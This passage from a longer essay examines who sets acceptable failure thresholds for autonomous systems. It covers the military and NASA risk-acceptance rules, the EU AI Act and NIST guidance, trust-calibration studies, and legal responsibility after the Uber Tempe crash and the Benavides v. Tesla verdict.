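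Titles have changed since 2020. In November 2025, the Pentagon announced that it would reorganise its program executive offices under portfolio acquisition executives (Lopez, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, 2026). The U.S. Air Force's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) made the change for that service on 4 July 2026, and treats the two titles as equivalent in its process guide until the underlying policy is updated. The notice doesn't mention safety risks, but portfolio acquisition executives have presumably taken over approving serious ones.

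Sending larger risks to more senior people stops a programme manager under deadline pressure from accepting a high risk alone. But the risk level depends on an estimate made by the lead systems engineer, who works for the programme manager. A hazard that could kill someone is rated "serious" if its probability over the item's life is two in a million, but only "medium" if it is just under one in a million. Showing by tests alone that the probability is below one in a million would take about 3 million item lifetimes without an accident. A small change in an assumption can therefore move the decision from an executive to the programme manager, and nobody could prove the change wrong.

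An analyst can also lower the risk level by splitting a hazard. A fatal hazard with a probability of five in a million is rated serious, but if it is split into ten entries of 0.5 in a million each, every entry is rated medium. The approving officials need to see the total probability as well as the individual entries.

### NASA's rules for accepting risk

NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), or NPR 8000.4C, first sets how much authority each manager has. It took effect in April 2022, and NASA lists its expiry date as 19 April 2027. NASA's *Updated Handbook Takes a Comprehensive and Integrated Approach to Risk Management* (2025) announced new guidance on applying it. The policy binds contractors, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, only to the extent specified in their contracts.

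For a safety or mission risk, the process works roughly like this:

1. A senior official sets the risk posture, meaning the general willingness to take risks. For human space flight, this is NASA's Administrator, and for science missions, it is the head of the science directorate.
2. The manager of each project or team writes acceptance criteria that fit the posture and agrees them with the organisation that assigned the work.
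3. If a risk meets the criteria, the manager may accept it, and signs a record of the evidence, the assumptions and the reasons.
4. A Technical Authority, a specialist with formally delegated responsibility for safety, engineering or health, checks that the evidence is sound, that the manager has the authority to decide and that the risk is acceptable.
5. If the specialist agrees, the manager reports the decision one level up. If not, the decision itself moves up a level.

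NASA's policy gives the example of a science module with a mass limit of 50 kg. The team and the organisation above it might agree that the team can manage the mass itself until the probability of exceeding 50 kg rises above a set figure, after which the higher organisation decides what to do. This resembles the earlier rule for an agent that acts alone on small risks and asks about larger ones.

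NASA makes one person, rather than a committee, accountable for each acceptance. A committee can bring in more expertise, but its members can each assume that someone else has checked the doubtful part. The policy also covers decisions that aren't usually called risk acceptance, such as cancelling a planned test or relaxing a safety requirement. If a plan has a 97% chance of success against a 99% requirement, a manager who lowers the requirement to 97% has accepted the extra risk and must justify it in the same way. Managers must also track the combined effect of all the risks they have accepted, which guards against the splitting problem in the military matrix.

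When people are at risk, NASA's policy requires formal consent on their behalf. Those taking the risk, such as astronauts or pilots, are represented by their official spokespersons and chain of supervisors, while the Administrator consents for the general public. This ensures that a named official considers the people at risk separately from the mission. But it is much weaker than the consent a surgeon needs from a patient, especially for the public, because the official who consents for them also runs the agency that wants to fly.

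### What the EU AI Act leaves to designers and operators

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, gives most of the decisions to the designer (the "provider"). Articles 9, 14 and 26 apply to high-risk systems, such as AI used as a safety component in an electricity network. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and cars and aircraft mainly follow their own EU laws.

Article 9 requires the designer to manage risks throughout the system's life. The designer must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and remove or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. For the remaining risks, the designer must add safeguards, give operators information and, where appropriate, train them. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the whole system, must then be "judged to be acceptable".

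The article gives no number and doesn't specify who judges what is acceptable. The designer makes the first judgment because it is responsible for complying. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, the designer also checks its own compliance before putting the system on the market. National authorities can intervene later, including when a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

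Article 9 also requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The designer must therefore set the threshold before testing and can't choose one to fit the results. The designer could still set a lenient threshold, and little in the article prevents this beyond the general duty to keep residual risk acceptable.

Article 14 covers human oversight. The designer must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with stronger measures for greater risks and more autonomy. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The operator supplies the overseers. Under Article 26, the operator, or deployer, has to:

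- follow the designer's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the designer and the authorities if it appears to present a risk even when used as instructed;
- report serious incidents and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

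Suppose the instructions for a grid-control system allow thresholds between 97% and 99.9%. The operator can choose within that range, but setting 95% would violate the instructions. If the change also counted as a "substantial modification" under Article 25, the operator would take on the designer's duties. The range the designer chooses therefore legally limits the operator, and a designer who wants operators to have more freedom has to assess a wider range before sale.

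These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The American counterpart, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and does not prescribe risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its goals. It asks organisations to set and document their own tolerance, measure risks against it, decide whether development or deployment should proceed, and record the residual risks to buyers and users. Limits already set by law or industry rules still apply. The framework also says that development and deployment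 should stop safely if the risk is unacceptable, for instance when severe harm is already occurring.

A company could follow every step of the framework with a tolerance of 10% or 0.001%. The framework makes the choice visible within the company, which helps a board or a customer who asks to see it. People outside the company who bear the risk may never learn the figure.

### Do operators use success estimates well?

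Leaving the limit to operators assumes they can use a stated probability sensibly. Several experiments have tested the related skill of knowing when to rely on a system that reports its confidence.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, gave 30 instructor pilots a decision aid for aircraft icing. Each flew 28 approaches in a simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its updated confidence in each case. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. Knowing the aid's overall reliability evidently wasn't enough for pilots to judge individual cases.

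Drivers can also benefit from seeing an automated car's uncertainty. *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin et al., 2013) describes a simulator study in which 59 Swedish drivers used an automated car in snow. Those who saw a continuous display of the car's ability to drive itself took over faster, on average, when they needed to. They reported less trust in the car but spent more time looking away from the road. They seem to have used the display to judge when they could safely look away, which would be dangerous if its estimates were wrong.

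Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues developed a measure for robots called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. One part of it simulates a task many times and compares the outcomes with the worst result the operator would accept. If the operator raises that minimum, the confidence score falls even though the robot has not changed. An operator reading the score therefore needs to know which definition of success it uses.

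Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested reports based on this measure in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*. In an online experiment, participants guided a simulated robot through a grid and could switch between steering it themselves and letting it steer. The researchers measured trust by how participants divided control. When the robot reported its self-assessment before the task, participants' reliance matched its ability more closely and their performance improved, but their self-reported trust rose only slightly. The simulation posed no real danger, so the size of the benefit may differ for a robot working near people.

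People can get better at judging when to rely on a model without making better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online participants to predict, with a model's help, whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants who saw the model's confidence followed the model more when its confidence was high, but their final decisions were not significantly more accurate. They had little knowledge that the model lacked, so they usually did no better than the model when it was unsure. Asking a person to approve a robot's doubtful plan likewise helps little unless the person can see something the robot missed.

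In all of these experiments, people decided when to rely on a system, but none had to choose between a 1% and a 0.1% limit, or work out what a 2% risk means over 1,000 plans. The results support giving operators an estimate for each plan, but they don't show that operators would set good limits. Operators may also stop using a system whose warnings annoy them. Hobbs and colleagues cite research in which frequent false alarms led pilots to switch off critical alarm systems.

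### Operator choice and fixed limits

The argument for letting operators set the threshold is that the right value depends on facts the designer and regulator don't have, such as the consequences of waiting. A designer who required a 95% chance of success for every customer would block some plans that were clearly worth trying and allow others that weren't.

That argument is weaker when the failure would harm someone other than the operator. An operator who is late with a delivery gains from a looser limit, while the people under the route get only the risk. A fixed limit protects them even if the operator is careless or under pressure. It is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can check a plan's record against 0.1% but not against "acceptable in the operator's judgment".

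Fixed limits give operators a reason to lower their estimate of the failure probability, because they can't raise the limit. In the military scheme, a slightly lower estimate avoids a senior review. Operators may also be able to choose a weather model that predicts milder conditions. Whoever sets a limit therefore also has to say how operators must estimate the probability and who checks the estimate.

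The two approaches can work together if the plan has a separate limit for each kind of failure. An operator could set the limits on missed goals and damage to its own equipment, while a regulator sets the limit on harm to outsiders. Planners such as p-Sulu can already handle separate limits. The designer would still have to prevent the operator from relabelling one kind of failure as another.

Even a limit that protects outsiders may need exceptions. A robot in a burning building might have a 5% chance of injuring a trapped person who would almost certainly die without help, and a fixed limit of 0.1% would keep it outside. Having a named person sign for an exception, as NASA does, would allow the rescue and leave a record, but only if that person can answer in time. The descent at Bennu was too quick for any reply from Earth, so for a descent like that, people would have to write any exception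 into the software beforehand.

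## Who is responsible when an accepted risk ends in harm?

A plan with a true 95% chance of success still fails one time in twenty, so a failure does not show that the person who approved it made a mistake. Suppose the minimum acceptable chance of success is 95%. One operator launches a drone at an estimated 96%, and it crashes. Another launches at 60%, and the flight succeeds. Anyone who judges by outcomes alone will punish the first operator and praise the second.

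People tend to let the outcome of a decision affect how they judge it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to students, giving them all the relevant information the decision-maker had. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when it had turned out well, although those who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count.

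A failure is still some evidence against the estimate, and how much depends on the stated risk. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the estimate was badly wrong and the real risk of failure was 20%. After one failure, Bayes' rule gives

P(estimate wrong | failure) = (10% × 20%) / (10% × 20% + 90% × stated risk)

| Stated risk of failure | Chance the estimate was wrong, before the failure | After the failure |
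|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 31% |
| 1% | 10% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 96% |

Suppose a plan that someone singled out in advance fails. If the threshold was a 95% chance of success, the failure is a reason to check the estimate, and if it was 99.9%, the estimate was probably wrong. But a fleet that runs 1,000 plans at a 0.1% risk each will have one failure on average, and the 999 successes would make a real risk of 20% almost impossible. An investigator therefore needs the failure rate over all comparable plans, including those that nobody looked into because they went well.

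An investigator can check the estimates against the failure rate. To judge the decision, the investigator also needs to know what the estimate was based on, which alternatives were available, why that threshold was chosen and who approved the plan. A plan with a 96% chance of success was a poor choice if a plan with a 99% chance would have needed almost no extra resources. People have to record this information before the outcome is known, because afterwards the danger seems more obvious than it was.

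Someone may have to compensate the victim even if nobody deserves blame, because a pedestrian's injury is just as bad whether the plan that caused it was well judged or reckless.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber both designed and operated the driving system. Its backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

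The software predicted where an object would go from its type and its past movements. But it did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it discarded an object's history whenever it reclassified it, which happened several times with Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification and predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
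| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternately unknown object and vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle, not in the car's path | None |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle, in the car's path | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle, in the car's path | Alert, and plan to slow gradually |
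| 0.02 | 39 mph | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The one-second delay was deliberate. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the backup driver took over. It did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, it braked hard only if braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

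Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The worry was reasonable. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the crash, although the NTSB doesn't say how many of those collisions followed needless braking.

But if failing to brake for a real person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, the car should brake whenever the chance that the hazard is real exceeds about 0.1%, even if nearly all such alarms are false. Leaving the decision to a person makes sense only if that person is likely to respond in time. Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads, so the chance that she would be looking away when a hazard appeared at a random moment was about one in three.

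The software also ignored severity once a collision was unavoidable, like a chance constraint that counts every failure alike. It would not brake hard just to reduce the speed of a 39 mph impact. But a rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that with the delay alone removed, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 30 to 35 mph, because the software could increase the braking only gradually. With the faster increase that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s. The larger failure occurred in the four seconds before the delay, when the software was tracking Herzberg without predicting that she would cross.

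Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving. The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. A car with its standard system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but in track tests by the British company Thatcham Research, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed substantially.

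### The findings and the prosecutions

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

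Uber had evidence that its human backup was unreliable. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It had cameras facing the drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

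Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Such experience can make a backup driver less reliable, since people watch a system less closely when it rarely fails. A designer therefore can't assume that the driver's error rate stays the same as the software improves.

The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars its reports from use as evidence in civil damages cases. Prosecutors had to decide for themselves whether anyone was criminally liable. Polk (2019), a county attorney, took the case because another office had previously worked with Uber. In March 2019, she found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons in her letter. She returned the question of charges against the driver to the other office and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should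 have seen. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the *Arizona State Law Journal* article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the prosecutor said her only job was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her there without a second employee and that a crash was bound to happen. The defence also said she was reading work messages while a television programme played on another phone, but investigators concluded that she was looking at the phone playing the programme.

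### Does the blame run out?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that there could be nobody to blame for what a learning machine does. We normally hold people responsible for a machine's actions only if they can predict and control its behaviour. If the machine learned that behaviour itself, its designer and operator may both be unable to predict or control it, and the machine isn't an appropriate target for blame.

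The Tempe crash is a poor example of such a gap, because people chose the delay, the discarded histories and the assumption that pedestrians cross at crosswalks. Uber could foresee people crossing elsewhere, since it trained its backup drivers to expect them. The changing classifications come closer to what Matthias had in mind, because engineers may be unable to predict each error of a learned classifier. But they can expect errors and design the braking to cope with them.

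Daniel Tigard denies the gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that responsibility takes several forms, and that people can be answerable for a technology even if they didn't control the outcome. On this view, Uber's managers must explain why they removed the second driver, whether or not they could have predicted this crash. Someone who believes in the gap can object that being answerable isn't the same as deserving blame. Hundreds of people may each have made a small, defensible choice, so that no one deserves much blame for a death.

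Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes culpability for harm, the ability to explain one's actions to others, the accountability of public bodies, and the active duty to prevent harm. The Tempe crash left little gap in culpability, since a court convicted someone. The clearer gaps were in prevention, because nobody at Uber had safety as their sole job, and in public accountability, because Arizona allowed the tests without examining the plan. Both of these gaps existed before the crash.

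In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human nearest to an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The human takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, while the system and its designer keep their reputations. The prosecutions fit this description, because Vasquez was the only person convicted and the company was not charged.

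The case only partly fits Elish's description, because the driver could have prevented the crash if she had been watching, and she broke a clear rule. Her guilt doesn't reduce Uber's, because moral blame need not add up to 100%. A court can be right to convict a distracted driver even if the company made distraction likely and relied on her anyway, as critics argue. Blaming the driver would have fit Elish's description fully if she had been attentive and Uber had given her only half a second to respond.

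Burton, Habli and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Gaps*, trace such problems to a "semantic gap" in engineering between what people want a system to do and what its designers specify. In Tempe, people wanted the car to avoid anyone in the road, but the specification did not assign a crossing goal to anyone outside a crosswalk. They connect this gap to gaps in moral responsibility and legal liability, because an incomplete specification makes it harder to say whose decision caused the harm and who should compensate the victim. The liability gap mattered less to Herzberg's family than the other two because the case was settled early. The semantic gap is the most troubling for a designer choosing a failure limit, because a 99.9% success rate on the specified cases does not measure how the system performs in a case the specification leaves out.

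### Negligence and defective products

Courts have to assign responsibility even where philosophers disagree. Under the law of negligence, a victim must usually show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. An American judge, Learned Hand, gave a well-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is required if

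B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the harm. Suppose a second backup driver costs $40 a trip and cuts the chance of a death from 1 in 50,000 trips to 1 in 200,000. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the second driver prevents an expected loss of $150 a trip. That is more than the $40 cost, so leaving the driver out is negligent by this test. It would be negligent even if the company required a 99.99% chance of a trip ending without a death and the trip met that threshold with a 99.998% chance.

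In product liability cases, courts judge the product rather than how careful its maker was. American courts usually treat a design as defective if its risks outweigh its benefits compared with a reasonable alternative, or if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A victim can use even a low failure rate as evidence against the designer by showing that another design would have had a lower one at little cost.

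The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or people are entitled to expect.

The directive makes that proof easier. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume a defect unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because the technology is complex. According to the preamble, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a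 product that can develop unexpected behaviour, which closes much of Matthias's gap as far as compensation is concerned.

Under the directive, a driver's inattention doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, though the victim's own fault can. In a crash like the one in Tempe, the manufacturer therefore couldn't defend against the family's claim by blaming the backup driver, but it might argue that Herzberg's own conduct should reduce the award. The parties could also dispute whether the directive covers a test car that its designer never sells.

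### Three roles in British law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. It separates three roles that Uber and Vasquez had divided informally.

| Role | Who holds it | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Usually the manufacturer or software developer | Ensuring that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally |
| Licensed operator | A company running journeys with nobody in charge on board | Overseeing the journeys and dealing with problems such as breakdowns |
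| User-in-charge | The person in the vehicle who can take over | Staying fit to drive, taking over when asked, and matters such as insurance |

While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge generally has immunity from prosecution for how it drives. The immunity ends if the car asks them to take over and they don't within the set time. The authorised company faces penalties ranging from fines to loss of its authorisation. It also commits an offence if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds safety information they require, and the offence is more serious if someone dies as a result. Compensation is handled separately under a 2018 Act, with the insurer paying the victim first and then able to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

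The Act would not have protected Vasquez. A vehicle can qualify as self-driving only if nobody has to watch the road, ready to intervene immediately. Uber's car needed someone to do this, so she would have had the responsibilities of an ordinary driver. The Act prevents a moral crumple zone by forbidding the designer of an authorised vehicle to rely on constant human attention, but test cars and driver-assistance systems still rely on it. In June 2025, the British government said it aimed to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

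### The verdict against Tesla

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided responsibility for a fatal crash by percentage. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. While reaching for a dropped phone, he went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, jurors found Tesla 33% responsible. They awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

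If the $42.6 million is Tesla's 33% share, the total compensation was about $129 million. Under the EU directive, the manufacturer of a defective product would owe the victims that full amount and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. The effect of assigning a percentage of blame therefore depends heavily on the legal system.

In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company shouldn't be punished when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a share of responsibility doesn't measure how bad the conduct was. A company could cause a third of a harm through an honest mistake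 or through deliberate deception, and normally only the deception would call for punishment.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. With compensation of $42.6 million, the limit would cut punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that the driver had been misled about its safety, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). On 9 November, Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reported that Tesla still blamed the driver's recklessness in its latest reported filing.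 The appeal was undecided at that point.

### Does writing the threshold down help the designer?

A written threshold is useful evidence of reasonable care because it can show that a designer thought about the risk, compared alternatives and chose a limit before knowing the outcome. It also corrects for outcome bias, because the jury can see how the decision looked before anyone was hurt. The operator also gets some protection if the designer's instructions state what the estimate covers.

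The same document can count against the company in court. A company that accepts a 0.001% risk of death per trip and plans a million trips has recorded that it expects ten deaths. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. The court relied on evidence that managers knew from crash tests that the fuel system was dangerous but rejected inexpensive fixes to save money. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a company more if it had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. Placing a higher value on each life didn't protect the company.

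A designer who writes nothing down and then claims ignorance has little protection if the danger was foreseeable, as it was in Tempe. Investigators held the lack of a formal safety plan against Uber, and under the EU directive, a manufacturer that fails to disclose evidence it has been ordered to produce risks having its product presumed defective. If a record shows only that the plan met a 99.9% threshold, a victim's lawyer will ask why the designer stopped there. The designer can answer if the record also lists the further precautions, what each would have cost, and how much risk it would have removed. Such a record will also rightly expose a designer who rejected a cheap and effective precaution.

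Even a careful record has limited value in a strict product liability case, because the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. The record may still help the defendant show that no safer design was practical, or defeat a claim for punitive damages.

### Is meeting a standard a defence?

Designers would like the stronger assurance that they can't be held liable for a system that meets the official standard. Their best argument is that a regulator is better placed than a jury to choose the failure limit, because a regulator can consider every trip and every person a technology might save, while a jury sees one victim and one failure. If each jury sets its own limit after the harm, the designer can't know in advance what is safe enough. In the Tesla appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) makes a related argument against a legal duty to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry.

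The opposing argument is that standards lag behind technology and often set only a minimum. Companies help write them, and a company that knew of a danger the standard overlooked would have no financial reason to fix it. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the appeals court that liability encourages innovation because it rewards safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026). Both groups have an interest in the outcome.

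The law mostly treats compliance as evidence, not as a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Under US vehicle-safety law, meeting a federal standard doesn't remove liability under ordinary injury law. Florida law is more favourable to designers and presumes that a product is not defective if it met the relevant government standards, but a victim can rebut the presumption. Under the EU directive, compliance is a full defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect, so a manufacturer that merely met a minimum can still be liable.

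A defence is easier to justify when a regulator has examined the particular design. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most state-law claims that its design was unsafe, because the regulator had already weighed that device's risks and benefits. No regulator had examined Uber's car in that way. Arizona required no application to test an automated car with a person inside, and there was no federal performance standard for automated driving.
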